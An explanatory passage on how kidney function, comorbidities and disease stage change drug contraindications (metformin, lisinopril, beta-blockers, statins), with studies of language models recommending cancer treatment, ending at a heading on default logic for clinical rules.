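Creatinine is an imperfect guide to kidney function because it comes largely from muscle. A muscular young man with reasonably healthy kidneys can have a fairly high level, higher than that of a frail old woman whose kidneys are much worse. The estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR) partly corrects for this by using creatinine together with factors such as age and sex to estimate how much blood the kidneys filter per minute.

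In April 2016, FDA (2016) replaced the creatinine limits with eGFR thresholds, in mL per minute per 1.73 square metres of body surface.

- Below 30, metformin is contraindicated, and patients already taking it should stop.
- Between 30 and 45, doctors should not normally start it. If a patient's eGFR falls below 45 during treatment, the doctor should weigh the benefits and risks of continuing.
- Doctors should measure eGFR before treatment and at least once a year afterwards, and more often in patients whose kidneys are likely to get worse.
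- Patients with an eGFR between 30 and 60 should stop metformin at or before a scan that uses iodine-based contrast dye. They can restart if their kidney function is stable 48 hours later.

The FDA gave two main reasons for changing the label. Studies had found metformin safe in people with mildly reduced kidney function and in some with moderately reduced function, and eGFR was a better measure of kidney function. One study it cited used the records of 51,675 Swedish patients. The FDA also noted that many doctors were already prescribing metformin to people with mild to moderate kidney disease. Prescribing against the label helped produce the evidence for changing it, but doctors who ignore a contraindication may choose their healthier patients, which would make the drug look safer than it is.

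Two groups of doctors had petitioned the FDA for a review. diaTribe's *Metformin is Safe for Over 1 Million More People* quotes an estimate by one of the petitioners, Silvio Inzucchi of Yale, that the change would make 780,000 to 1.6 million more Americans eligible. Inzucchi would have liked the FDA to add that patients with an eGFR between 30 and 45 should take half the dose.

The metformin label still uses these kidney function thresholds, but places them under two headings. PrescriberPoint's *Metformin Hydrochloride Prescribing Information* lists an eGFR below 30, metabolic acidosis (too much acid in the blood) and allergy to metformin as contraindications. The label text on NDClist includes the advice against starting metformin at an eGFR between 30 and 45 in the warning about lactic acidosis.

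Three invented patients show how the change works. Their eGFR values come from the standard 2021 CKD-EPI equation, which uses creatinine, age and sex.

| Patient | Creatinine (mg/dL) | eGFR | Old creatinine limit | Starting metformin now | Already taking metformin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Man, 45 | 1.5 | 58 | Ruled out | Acceptable | Continue, with yearly tests |
| Woman, 78 | 1.3 | 42 | Not ruled out | Not recommended | Weigh benefits and risks |
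| Man, 70 | 2.6 | 26 | Ruled out | Contraindicated | Stop |

The 45-year-old can now take metformin, although he would have to pause it for a contrast scan. The 70-year-old shouldn't take it under either rule. The woman has lower creatinine than the younger man, but her kidneys filter less. She could take metformin under the old limit, but starting it is not recommended under the new one. The revision therefore loosened the rule for most people but tightened it for some.

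Whether metformin is appropriate for her also depends on whether she already takes it. If she has just developed diabetes, her doctor should probably choose something else. If she has taken metformin for ten years without trouble and her eGFR has gradually fallen to 42, staying on it may be sensible. A record with only her diagnoses and test results would not be enough to distinguish these cases.

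Whether the label allows her to start metformin also depends on where she lives. The EMA's *Use of metformin to treat diabetes now expanded* (2016) permits the drug for people with a filtration rate between 30 and 59, with added guidance on doses and monitoring, so a European doctor could start her on it.

The risk of metformin build-up rises gradually as kidney function declines, with no sudden change at the eGFR threshold of 30. The eGFR is also an estimate, so a patient with a result of 31 may have a true rate of 28. Fixed limits are still useful because doctors can apply them quickly and consistently. But a program that approves metformin at 31 and forbids it at 29 should at least show the doctor how close the result is to the limit.

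### What a full record needs

The US lisinopril label is available as a structured, machine-readable file with standard codes for many facts, including the route (by mouth) and the tablet's colour, shape and width (the 30 mg tablet is red and 9 mm across). The contraindications are written in ordinary sentences, so a program has to interpret the text to find out who must not take the drug.

A database that replaced those sentences would need several fields for each contraindication or warning. The table shows their values for three of the cases above.

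| Field | Lisinopril and narrowed renal arteries | Lisinopril and pregnancy | Metformin and kidney function |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drug and route | Lisinopril alone, by mouth | Lisinopril alone, by mouth | Metformin, by mouth |
| Condition | Renal artery stenosis | Pregnancy | Reduced kidney function |
| Severity or threshold | Both arteries, or the artery to an only kidney | Any stage, once detected | eGFR from 30 to 45 |
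| Strength | Caution: low dose and close supervision | Boxed warning: stop as soon as possible | Starting not recommended; if already taking it, weigh benefits and risks |
| Reason | Kidney function may fall | Injury or death of the fetus | Build-up of the drug, with a risk of lactic acidosis |
| Source and date | Irish label, March 2025 | US label, February 2026 | FDA, April 2016 |

The drug field has to identify the exact product. Patients with a creatinine clearance between 10 and 30 mL per minute can take lisinopril alone at a reduced starting dose. But the label text on Medthority for a tablet that combines lisinopril with the diuretic hydrochlorothiazide lists a clearance below 30 as a contraindication. If a database files both products under "lisinopril", one of them will have the wrong rule.

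A precaution can depend on how a drug is given as well as which drug it is. Under the FDA's metformin rules, a patient about to receive contrast dye into an artery should stop metformin whatever their eGFR. For dye into a vein, the patient should stop only if their eGFR is between 30 and 60 or they have a history of liver disease, alcoholism or heart failure.

Severity is often the hardest field to fill because labels use vague words. British doctors have to decide whether a narrowing is "significant" before ruling out ramipril. MedsInfo's *Tritace PI* (2024), an Australian ramipril label, uses "haemodynamically relevant", meaning the narrowing affects blood flow. Neither phrase gives a percentage. A developer who turns one of them into a number, such as a 70% narrowing, is making a medical judgement that the label doesn't, and the record should show who made it.

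Recording the reason for a warning helps with cases the written rule doesn't cover. Someone who knows that ACE inhibitors endanger kidneys with narrowed arteries by removing the effect of angiotensin II can see that the warning should apply to the whole class, even if a drug's label omits it. Knowing the reason also helps identify when a restriction might end, such as the one on lisinopril once the arteries are open again.

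Nobody can settle a conflict between two records without knowing their sources and dates. A database could easily contain both the old creatinine limit for metformin and the eGFR thresholds, since textbooks and articles from before 2016 are still in circulation. The two rules give different answers for the 45-year-old man, and only their dates show which one to follow. The American and European rules are both current but give different answers for the 78-year-old woman, so the program also needs information about which country's rule applies.

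## Comorbidities

Many of the contraindications and warnings on drug labels concern a second disease. A comorbidity is a disease that a patient has besides the main one a doctor is treating. Multimorbidity is a related term that doesn't single out one disease as the main one. NICE, which writes national clinical guidelines for England, defines it as two or more long-term conditions, and includes frailty, chronic pain and hearing loss as well as diseases such as diabetes.

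When a patient has both diabetes and heart failure, each condition is a comorbidity in questions about drugs for the other. The patient may end up taking all the drugs recommended across the answers to both questions.

### Four effects of a second disease

A second disease can make a treatment dangerous, change the appropriate dose or the expected benefit, or require another treatment that conflicts with the first.

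A comorbidity can make an effective drug dangerous. Pioglitazone lowers blood sugar in type 2 diabetes, but it also makes the body retain fluid, which can worsen heart failure. *Drug-disease and drug-drug interactions* (Dumbreck, Flynn and colleagues, 2015) describes a 72-year-old man with newly diagnosed diabetes who already has heart failure. Pioglitazone would probably lower his blood sugar as well as anyone's, but his heart failure is a contraindication.

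A comorbidity can change the dose of a treatment that is still right for the patient, as with levothyroxine, which replaces missing thyroid hormone. Younger adults with healthy hearts usually start on a full dose based on body weight. For people with a history of cardiovascular disease, NICE's thyroid guideline suggests starting at 25 to 50 micrograms a day and increasing gradually, according to *Making clinical guidelines work for people with multiple long term conditions* (Pretorius, Bartle and colleagues, 2026). Thyroid hormone makes the heart work harder, so a sudden full dose could bring on chest pain in these patients.

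A second disease can increase the benefit of a drug. NICE's *Type 2 diabetes in adults*, updated in February 2026, recommends metformin and an SGLT-2 inhibitor (a drug that makes the kidneys pass sugar into the urine) for people with no relevant comorbidity. If the patient also has arteries narrowed by fatty deposits, NICE adds semaglutide injections, because they reduced serious events such as heart attacks in a population consisting mostly of such patients. The committee did not find good enough evidence of benefit or value for money to recommend semaglutide for people with diabetes alone.

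A comorbidity can also reduce a drug's benefit by shortening the patient's life. Suppose a bone drug prevents one hip fracture a year for every 100 people who take it (the numbers are invented). For a woman expected to live ten years, the drug has roughly a 10% chance of preventing a hip fracture. If she also has advanced cancer and is expected to live one year, the chance is 1%, but any stomach side effects would start just as soon.

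Drugs for a second disease can also reduce a treatment's benefit. NICE points out that each extra preventive drug may reduce absolute risk by less than the one before. If a patient's risk of a heart attack is 20% and each drug cuts the remaining risk by a quarter, the first drug removes 5 percentage points, the second 3.75 and the third about 2.8.

In another of Dumbreck and colleagues' cases, treatments for different conditions conflict. A 63-year-old woman develops depression three months after a heart attack. She takes aspirin and clopidogrel to prevent clots, and buys ibuprofen for her knees. SSRIs, the usual first choice of antidepressant, increase the risk of bleeding when combined with any of these drugs. She and her doctor choose mirtazapine, an antidepressant without this interaction, and replace the ibuprofen with a different painkiller. The doctor also offers a drug to protect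 her stomach, but she declines because she is still getting used to five heart drugs.

Comorbidities can affect one patient's treatment in several ways. The 72-year-old man also has kidney disease, with an eGFR of 37, and takes warfarin for an irregular heartbeat. Metformin would need close kidney monitoring, and a sulphonylurea, another common diabetes drug, could interfere with his warfarin treatment. He chooses metformin, although an American doctor following the FDA's later advice would not normally start it at that eGFR.

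### One patient and five guidelines

*Clinical Practice Guidelines and Quality of Care for Older Patients* (Boyd, Darer and colleagues, 2005) examines what would happen if a doctor followed every relevant guideline at once. The hypothetical patient is a 79-year-old woman with high blood pressure, type 2 diabetes, osteoarthritis, osteoporosis and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, all of moderate severity. Where the guidelines allowed a choice, the researchers picked cheap generic drugs with fewer side effects and less frequent doses.

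She still ended up with 12 drugs. On a typical day she would take 19 doses at five different times, plus another tablet once a week. The drugs would have cost her $406 a month without insurance. The guidelines also included 14 other tasks for her, including diet, exercise and foot care.

Some of the recommendations worked against each other. The patient's arthritis drug, naproxen, is an anti-inflammatory painkiller (NSAID) that can raise blood pressure and weaken the diuretic she takes to lower it. It also increases the risk of bleeding when combined with her aspirin. The diuretic can raise her blood sugar, though probably not by much, and calcium tablets can reduce the absorption of her osteoporosis drug. The osteoporosis guideline recommended weight-bearing exercise, which the diabetes guideline advised some people with advanced nerve damage in their feet to avoid.

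Boyd and colleagues reviewed nine guidelines. Seven included specific advice for patients with one other disease, but only four included even general guidance for patients with several. The osteoporosis and COPD guidelines included neither.

A good doctor would probably drop some of the 12 drugs, and guidelines assume that doctors will use their judgement. A program that answered one question per disease would have no basis for dropping any, because each drug is correct for the disease it treats. Boyd and colleagues worried similarly about schemes that pay doctors for following guidelines, since a doctor who sensibly left something out could lose money.

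### Interactions across twelve guidelines

A single invented patient can't show how common such conflicts are, and Dumbreck and colleagues suspected that studies of carefully chosen patients exaggerate the problem. For each of NICE's guidelines on type 2 diabetes, heart failure and depression, they checked the recommended drugs against 11 other conditions and the drugs NICE recommended for them.

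A family doctor and two pharmacists looked up the interactions in the *British National Formulary* (BNF), the standard British drug reference. They counted a drug-disease interaction if the BNF advised against the drug for all or most people with the disease or, for chronic kidney disease, if it advised changing the dose. They counted a drug-drug interaction if the BNF listed it as potentially serious, which refers to the severity of the harm, not its likelihood.

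| Guideline | Drug-disease interactions | Of these, with chronic kidney disease | Drug-drug interactions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Type 2 diabetes | 32 | 27 | 133 |
| Heart failure | 10 | 10 | 111 |
| Depression | 6 | 6 | 89 |

The guidelines mentioned few of these interactions. The diabetes guideline covered one of its drug-disease interactions and two of its drug-drug interactions. The heart failure guideline covered one drug-disease interaction and none of the 111 drug-drug interactions. The depression guideline warned only about bleeding when patients combine SSRIs with aspirin or NSAIDs.

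Kidney disease dominates the drug-disease counts partly because the counts include dose changes, which make up 22 of its 43 entries. Without dose changes, it still accounts for 21 of the remaining 26 interactions, which makes sense because the kidneys remove so many drugs from the body. The counts also depend on the reference book. One manufacturer's text for the antidepressant amitriptyline listed any past heart attack as a contraindication, while the BNF listed only the immediate recovery period.

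### What guideline bodies have changed

In 2016 NICE published a separate guideline on multimorbidity. It notes that the evidence behind single-disease recommendations often comes from people without multimorbidity, and recommends that doctors review each treatment with the patient. It recommends this review for anyone prescribed 15 or more regular medicines. The guideline mostly covers how to conduct the review, and refers doctors to screening tools for the risks of particular drugs.

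NICE has also replaced the 2009 diabetes guideline that Dumbreck and colleagues examined. The 2026 version bases drug choice on comorbidities, with separate recommendations for people with heart failure, for example. For a patient with more than one comorbidity, it recommends that the doctor and patient decide together which to prioritise, taking account of contraindications and other medicines. That seems reasonable, but a program would need the patient's preferences as input before it could apply the recommendation.

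Pretorius and colleagues reviewed 56 NICE guidelines on single conditions and found that 55 gave some advice for patients who also had another specific condition. Only 11 referred to multiple long-term conditions, and none had a section on them. Of 4,256 possible pairings between a guideline's main condition and another condition, the guidelines covered 379, or 9%. They covered 30% of pairings within the same organ system and 7% of the rest. The gap was widest for cardiovascular guidelines, which covered 44% and 5% respectively.

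Many of the missing pairings may not need advice, so the 9% should not be judged against a target of 100%. The low figure for diseases in different organ systems is more worrying, because a specialist who treats one disease may know little about the other.

Guidelines written specifically for older people who have several diseases or take many drugs also have weaknesses. *Quality and recommendations of guidelines for multimorbidity and polypharmacy in older adults* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 of them. Fifteen covered how to assess interactions, but the median score for rigour of development was only about 17%.

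### Why checking pairs is not enough

Most interaction advice covers pairs, either a drug and a disease or two drugs. With n conditions there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples, so twenty conditions give 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. If each condition has three stages that matter, the totals rise to 1,710 and 30,780.

*Improving the external validity of clinical trials* (Fortin and Smith, 2013) cites a trial in which 424 people with type 2 diabetes had 189 different conditions between them. Those conditions could form 17,766 pairs and about 1.1 million triples, so most triples could not have occurred in any participant. Trials that exclude people with several diseases provide even less information about these combinations.

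Checking every pair of facts isn't enough, because a combination can be dangerous even when no pair within it is. Suppose a patient has lost his right kidney, has a narrowed artery to his left kidney, and is about to start the ACE inhibitor ramipril. A program that checks the British label's contraindications two facts at a time would miss this one, which depends on all three facts.

| Facts checked | Result | Reason |
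| --- | --- | --- |
| Ramipril and a narrowed left artery | Passes | A healthy right kidney would provide a reserve |
| Ramipril and no right kidney | Passes | A left kidney with a normal artery can keep filtering |
| Narrowed left artery and no right kidney | Passes | Without the drug, angiotensin II helps to maintain filtration |
| All three | Contraindicated | The only kidney depends on angiotensin II, and ramipril stops its production |

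Passing means only that the label does not forbid the drug, and a doctor would still monitor the patient's kidneys. The program could catch this case if its developer added "narrowed artery to an only kidney" as a single condition, since the British label contains that rule. But this fix works only for combinations already known to be dangerous.

A well-known combination of three drugs looks like a similar case. Boyd's 79-year-old takes lisinopril, a diuretic and naproxen together at breakfast. The diuretic reduces blood volume, naproxen stops the vessel leading into each kidney filter from widening to compensate, and lisinopril relaxes the vessel leading out. All three changes reduce the pressure that drives filtration. Doctors call the combination the "triple whammy", a name that dates from 2000 according to *Frequency and Profiles of Drug Combinations Constituting the Triple Whammy in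 Japan*. Boyd and colleagues' table of conflicts doesn't include the combination, though it does include the increased risk of kidney failure that NSAIDs can cause in people with high blood pressure.

*NSAID-Induced acute kidney injury risk in patients on renin-angiotensin system inhibitors*, a Japanese study of insurance claims, found about twice the rate of sudden kidney damage in people taking a renin-angiotensin system inhibitor, a diuretic and an NSAID as in people taking only the first two. That comparison can't show whether the harm requires all three drugs. In *Drug-specific risks of acute kidney injury associated with triple whammy therapy*, Kunitsu, Abe and colleagues (2026) studied 92,880 people who had had such damage, comparing periods when the same person was taking different drugs. The rate on all three was almost the same as on a diuretic and an NSAID without the inhibitor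 (ratio 1.01, 95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.19).

So the danger may come from just two of the drugs, and a program could catch it by flagging diuretics taken with NSAIDs. The evidence is observational, and people often take diuretics when they are already ill, which could exaggerate the risk from diuretics. The evidence also came late. More than 20 years after the combination got its name, *Acute Kidney Injury associated with "Triple whammy" combination*, a plan for a systematic review, still described its kidney risk as not deeply investigated. Less well-known three-drug combinations have presumably had much less attention.

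### Most combinations are harmless

One objection is that most of these combinations do no harm, and that a complete list would make the few that matter hard to find. Dumbreck and colleagues' results support the first part. The three main guidelines they examined recommended 47 drugs or drug classes, each of which could be paired with ten other conditions, excluding kidney disease. Of these 470 pairs, the panel flagged five, all between diabetes drugs and heart failure.

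A drug may be the right choice even when it is flagged as a risk for another of the patient's conditions. Dumbreck and colleagues cite a US survey in which a fifth of older adults took a drug for one condition that could worsen another. These drugs included beta blockers taken for heart disease by people with COPD, although the benefit outweighs the risk for most such patients.

Dumbreck and colleagues suggest that guideline writers choose which drug interactions to mention by how common and how severe they are. Statins can cause muscle damage when combined with ciclosporin, a second-line drug for rheumatoid arthritis, but only 1.4% of people with type 2 diabetes also have rheumatoid arthritis. A diabetes guideline could reasonably leave this interaction out. It is harder to decide whether a depression guideline should mention the interaction between SSRIs and the painkiller tramadol. The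 combination can cause serotonin syndrome, which is occasionally fatal. The risk seems low, but more than 27% of people with depression also have a painful condition.

Leaving out rare combinations is sensible for a printed guideline, but a patient who takes both a statin and ciclosporin still needs the warning. Software can keep the full list and show only the entries that match the patient. Boyd's patient has five diseases, which make just ten pairs and ten triples, but her 12 drugs make 66 pairs and 220 triples. The program would still have to rank the matches, or doctors might start ignoring its alerts.

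The objection is weaker for triples, because a missing entry may only mean that nobody has studied the combination. A program could handle unstudied combinations by grouping drugs according to the harm they can cause. Dumbreck and colleagues sorted interactions into categories such as bleeding, kidney or potassium problems, and effects on the brain. With similar categories, the program could detect that the woman with depression already takes three drugs that promote bleeding, and that an SSRI would be a fourth, without a study of all four together. The check would be crude, because a simple count treats weak and strong effects alike, and it would miss other kinds of conflict, such as the calcium tablets that interfere with an osteoporosis drug.

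## Disease stage and the timing of treatment

Even a patient with only one disease may need different treatments at different times. Disease stage is how far a disease has advanced, as judged by a defined scale or a measured threshold. The diagnosis often keeps the same name across stages, so a program given only the name can recommend a treatment years too early or too late.

### How doctors define stage

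Doctors stage most solid cancers with the TNM system. T describes the size or local extent of the tumour, N whether the cancer has reached nearby lymph nodes, and M whether it has spread to distant organs. Together they give an overall stage, usually from I to IV. A difference of one stage can change the treatment. *Confirmation of Large Language Models in Head and Neck Cancer Staging* gives the example of cancer in the nasopharynx, the space behind the nose. Guidelines recommend radiotherapy alone for a T1 tumour with no affected lymph nodes, but recommend adding chemotherapy during radiotherapy from T2 onwards.

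Most people with liver cancer also have a damaged liver, which limits the treatments they can tolerate. The Barcelona Clinic Liver Cancer (BCLC) system therefore considers liver function and the patient's ability to carry out daily activities as well as the extent of the tumour. Guidelines favour treatments that may cure the cancer, such as surgery, at stage A and recommend drugs that act throughout the body at stage C.

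In other diseases the stage depends on a measurement, as with the eGFR thresholds for metformin. For heart failure the key measurement is the ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat. Doctors generally call 40% or less "reduced", and several heart failure drugs have their clearest benefit in patients at or below that level.

Functional classes describe what the patient can do. In the New York Heart Association system, class I patients have no symptoms during ordinary activity, and class IV patients have symptoms even at rest. Guidelines recommend an implanted defibrillator, which shocks the heart out of dangerous rhythms, for many patients in classes II and III with a low ejection fraction. They advise against it for most patients who remain in class IV despite treatment and can't have a transplant or a mechanical pump, because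 these patients are likely to die of heart failure soon even if the device works.

In some emergencies, treatment depends on the time since onset. Doctors normally give clot-dissolving drugs for a stroke within 4.5 hours of the first symptoms. After that, there is usually less brain tissue left to save, but the drug can still cause bleeding. Doctors therefore treat only selected patients, often after special scans. If someone wakes up with symptoms, doctors count from the last time anyone saw the person well.

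### Beta-blockers in heart failure

Beta-blockers make the heart beat more slowly and less forcefully by blocking the effects of adrenaline and related hormones on it. In heart failure, the heart already pumps too weakly for the body's needs. According to *Finn Waagstein and the paradigm shift in the treatment of heart failure* (Lorenz and Ravens, 2025), doctors in the 1960s therefore considered beta-blockers contraindicated, and a medical student who suggested them would have failed the pharmacology exam.

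One night in 1972, Waagstein, a cardiologist in Gothenburg, was treating a patient with severe heart failure whose lungs had filled with fluid and whose heart rate was 120 beats a minute. Oxygen, morphine and diuretics hadn't helped. After he gave small, repeated doses of a beta-blocker, the heart rate fell to 70 and the fluid began to clear within minutes.

He and his colleagues then added beta-blockers to the usual drugs of seven patients with advanced chronic heart failure, for an average of 5.4 months. All seven improved. When the team published the results in 1975, other cardiologists called them irresponsible and "insane". Some of the doubt was fair, since seven patients with no comparison group might have recovered anyway. The team answered with a study in which patients improved on the drug, got worse when they stopped it, and improved again when they restarted.

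Large trials took much longer, partly because drug companies worried that failure would damage the reputation of beta-blockers as blood pressure drugs. In 1993 Waagstein and colleagues published a trial of metoprolol in 383 patients with an enlarged heart and an ejection fraction below 40%. The drug improved symptoms and heart function and helped prevent deterioration. Later trials showed that patients lived longer on bisoprolol, metoprolol or carvedilol. *Landmark clinical trials shaping contemporary guideline-directed medical therapy for heart failure* cites combined analyses in which beta-blockers cut deaths by 30% to 35% among people with an ejection fraction of 40% or less. The beta-blocker bucindolol did not significantly reduce deaths, so even in this group the benefit depends on which beta-blocker the patient takes.

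Both the old fear and the later results make sense. When the heart is weak, the body releases more adrenaline-like hormones, which keep the circulation going in the short term but damage the heart muscle over months and years. A beta-blocker weakens the hormones' effects, which reduces the damage but also takes away some of the support. A stable patient can usually tolerate that loss if the dose starts low and rises gradually, but it may be too much for a patient in acute decompensation, a sudden worsening in which fluid builds up and the circulation may fail.

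*Beta Blockers Improve Prognosis When Used Early in Patients with Cardiogenic Shock*, an analysis of a French registry, describes beta blockers as still contraindicated when the circulation is unstable and the heart may soon be unable to supply the organs. The paper also cites the STRONG-HF trial, in which people admitted with acute heart failure could start full doses of standard drugs early, once they were stable.

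| Patient with heart failure | Starting a beta-blocker |
| --- | --- |
| Stable, ejection fraction 40% or less | Recommended, from a low dose |
| Stable, normal ejection fraction | Benefit for heart failure doubtful |
| Unstable circulation, at risk of shock | Contraindicated |
| Recently stabilised in hospital, low ejection fraction | Often possible, with close monitoring |

Starting a beta-blocker and staying on one are separate questions, as with metformin. The French analysis found no robust data on whether people in cardiac intensive care should continue a beta-blocker they already take. Waagstein's patient in 1972 was in the kind of crisis where doctors remain most cautious about beta-blockers, and that one recovery did not show that the treatment was safe for others in the same state.

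The evidence narrowed the contraindication from heart failure in general to unstable heart failure. A database built from a 1980s textbook would wrongly keep the drug from most patients who need it. Deleting the entry would remove the protection for unstable patients, so the developer has to add the disease stage to it instead.

Doctors can also be slow to revise a rule. *The Use of β-Blockers in Heart Failure with Reduced Ejection Fraction* reports that β-blockers are underused, partly because doctors wrongly treat some comorbidities as absolute contraindications.

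### Stopping statins near the end of life

In late-stage illness, comfort and daily function often become more important than preventing future disease. For example, cholesterol-lowering statins take about two years to benefit people who have never had cardiovascular disease, which is too late for someone with a few months to live.

*Safety and Benefit of Discontinuing Statin Therapy* (Kutner, Blatchford et al., 2015) tested whether patients who may be in their last year of life can stop taking statins. The researchers enrolled 381 people who had taken a statin for at least three months and had recently become less able to function. For each patient, a doctor had said they would not be surprised if the patient died within a year. The average age was 74, about half had cancer, and 58% had a history of cardiovascular disease. The researchers randomly assigned 189 people to stop the statin and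 192 to continue.

Within 60 days, 23.8% of those who stopped had died, compared with 20.3% of those who continued. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the 90% confidence interval ran from 3.5 percentage points fewer deaths among those who stopped to 10.5 points more. The trial missed its main target because the upper end of that interval exceeded the 5-point limit the researchers had set for calling stopping "noninferior", meaning not unacceptably worse.

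The other results were more reassuring. Median survival was 229 days for those who stopped and 190 for those who continued, though chance could again explain the difference. Thirteen people who stopped had a cardiovascular event, compared with 11 who continued. Quality of life was slightly better after stopping, at 7.11 against 6.85 on a ten-point scale, and stopping saved an average of $716 per patient.

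Kutner and colleagues conclude that stopping statins is safe. Stopping seems a reasonable choice for these patients, but the main result does not support so strong a conclusion. Everyone knew who had stopped, which could have affected the quality-of-life scores. Those scores improved most clearly in how supported people felt, and physical symptoms barely changed, so relief from side effects is a doubtful explanation. The trial also excluded people whose doctors thought they needed a statin.

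The researchers had trouble predicting survival as well. They planned for 1,200 participants and a median survival of 13 weeks. Partway through, the median was about nine months, and the original design would have needed more than 30,000 people. They switched the main outcome to deaths within 60 days, which required far fewer participants.

Stopping statins can harm older people who aren't close to death. The STREAM trial, which Campbell (2026) describes in *STREAM*, randomly assigned 1,880 people aged 70 or over to stop or continue statins. All had at least two chronic conditions but no known cardiovascular disease. Over a median of 103 weeks, 12.7% of those who stopped had a heart attack or stroke or died, compared with 9.2% of those who continued. The investigators estimated one extra event over two years for every 40 people who stopped.

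STREAM nevertheless met its own noninferiority target, because people who stopped averaged only two fewer weeks free of these events over two years, within the 5.2 weeks the researchers had allowed. A model that relied only on the word "noninferior" could miss the extra events. Rita Redberg, one of the investigators, said that stopping is safe for most people in this group but that the small added risk rules out a general recommendation to stop.

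*Statin deprescribing plain language summary* (2025) suggests that people aged 65 or over continue statins unless they are near the end of life. The accompanying *Statin deprescribing information pamphlet* (2025) sets that boundary at a life expectancy of one year. The boundary is sensible in principle but hard to apply, because no blood test measures life expectancy and Kutner and colleagues' early estimate was too low by a factor of about three.

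### Working out the stage from a record

Suppose a patient's record contains a code for heart failure and a two-year-old scan showing an ejection fraction of 35%. According to a nurse's note from this morning, the patient can't breathe lying flat, has gained four kilograms in a week and has a blood pressure of 85/50. The term "acute decompensation" doesn't appear anywhere in the record. A program that read only the code and the scan would suggest starting a beta-blocker, which could be dangerous in the patient's current condition.

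Not all diagnosis codes include the disease stage. In ICD-10, the international coding system, the codes for chronic kidney disease include it, but those for breast cancer give the tumour's position in the breast and not its stage. The stage may instead be in a pathology report or a letter, or the reader may have to work it out from several documents. *CancerGUIDE* (2025), which had oncologists match 121 lung cancer cases to guideline treatments, describes this kind of work as slow and prone to error.

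Some of the necessary facts may be missing altogether. A Korean liver cancer registry used in one of the AI tests below lacked complete laboratory data for 2,842 of 19,774 patients, about 14%, and had no record of daily functioning for another 168. Without those facts, a program can't reliably assign a BCLC stage.

A recorded stage can also be out of date. Doctors usually keep the cancer stage assigned at diagnosis, even if the disease later spreads. A record of "Stage II breast cancer, 2021" may therefore belong to a woman whose cancer has since spread to her bones and who needs quite different treatment. A program should look for later scans before it uses the recorded stage. For a stroke, treatment depends on the time since symptoms began, which increases while the patient waits for the scan.

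### Tests of AI on cancer treatment

Early language models did poorly at choosing cancer treatment. *A Narrative Review on the Application of Large Language Models* describes work in which GPT-3.5 often mixed incorrect treatments with correct ones. Newer models do better, at least when someone has already determined the cancer's stage.

In *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer*, Krollmann, Hunger and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 30 patients from a German hospital who had undergone surgery for cancer of the pancreas, stomach, colon or rectum. The model received the relevant guidelines and a structured summary that included the cancer stage, then recommended the next treatment. The researchers ran each case three times and took the majority answer. A surgical oncologist had separately worked out what the German guidelines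 recommended.

The model's recommendations fully matched the guidelines in 21 of the 30 cases. The recommendations of the hospital's tumour board, the specialists who decide on treatment, also matched in 21, though not always the same ones.

| Stage | Patients | Model fully agreed with guidelines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I | 10 | 10 |
| II | 10 | 5 |
| III | 8 | 6 |
| IV | 2 | 0 |

The model did best on the earliest cancers, but there were too few patients to show a steady decline with stage. The type of cancer may explain part of the pattern. The model agreed least often on colorectal cancer, which only one of the ten stage I patients had, compared with five of the ten in stage II. Departing from a guideline is also not always a mistake, since the specialists did so as often as the model and may have had good reasons.

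The researchers also compared the answers with European and American guidelines. The three runs agreed completely in only 61 of the 90 combinations of patient and guideline, so someone who asked the same question again could have received different advice.

A larger test in breast cancer had a less encouraging result. In *Agentic systems for breast cancer treatment recommendations*, De Almeida, Borges and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems on cases from 72 patients at a Brazilian clinic, 18 at each stage from I to IV. Medical students supervised by a doctor wrote the case summaries. Another AI model was given the oncologists' actual decisions and wrote 1,147 scoring criteria, which added points for good recommendations and deducted them for bad ones. The best system, a group of Claude Opus 4.8 agents that could search the medical literature, scored 0.594 out of 1.

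The criteria carried different weights and covered tests as well as treatments, so the 59% figure is not the share of treatment plans that were right. The criteria also reflect one clinic's decisions and an AI model's reading of them. An oncologist who reviewed the answers by hand found clinically important errors, including missing recommendations, outdated claims and overconfidence.

Both tests used cases that people had already summarised, which removes much of the difficulty of working with a real record. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) makes staging a separate task, in which the model must interpret the patient's evidence and assign the TNM categories itself.

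Even a correct stage may not be enough to choose a treatment. *Evaluating the clinical utility of large language models for hepatocellular carcinoma treatment* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared the advice of three older models with the treatment that 13,614 patients in the Korean registry had received. Patients whose treatment matched ChatGPT 4o's advice had about a 26% lower risk of death at BCLC stage A, after adjustment for other differences, but a 65% higher risk at stage C.

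This doesn't show that the model's advice would have harmed the stage C patients, because those whose treatment differed from the advice were healthier to begin with. The model tended to follow the guidelines and suggest drugs or supportive care, while doctors often treated the tumour directly when the liver still worked well and the cancer had not spread far. Among the stage C patients whose treatment matched the model's advice, 62.4% had cancer outside the liver, compared with 23.7% of those whose treatment differed.

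## Writing conditions as rules

In the cancer tests, the language models had to work out from prose which facts about a patient mattered. Developers can instead write each condition as an explicit rule that a program applies the same way every time, as they have done in medicine since the 1970s. Such rules need an unusual kind of logic, because a new diagnosis can cancel a recommendation that was previously correct.

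### Why ordinary logic fits badly

In classical logic, adding a fact never removes a conclusion. Given the rule "everyone with high blood pressure should get lisinopril" and the fact that a patient has high blood pressure, a program concludes that the patient should get lisinopril. If a scan then shows narrowing in both renal arteries, the developer can add that fact, but the same conclusion still follows from the rule.

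The developer could add a second rule that nobody with narrowing in both renal arteries should get lisinopril. The program would then conclude both that the patient should get the drug and that they shouldn't. In classical logic a contradiction implies every other statement, so the program could also prove unrelated claims, such as that the patient needs an appendectomy.

A better attempt puts the exception inside the first rule, which then covers only people with high blood pressure who don't have narrowing in both arteries. But the program can't apply this rule without proof that a patient doesn't have this narrowing, and few patients have had the scan. It would need similar proof for every other exception, so almost nobody would get a recommendation.

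Doctors usually start from the general claim and withdraw it if they learn something that defeats it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) calls such reasoning defeasible and gives medical diagnosis as an example. A defeasible rule is one whose conclusion stands until further information defeats it.

### Default logic

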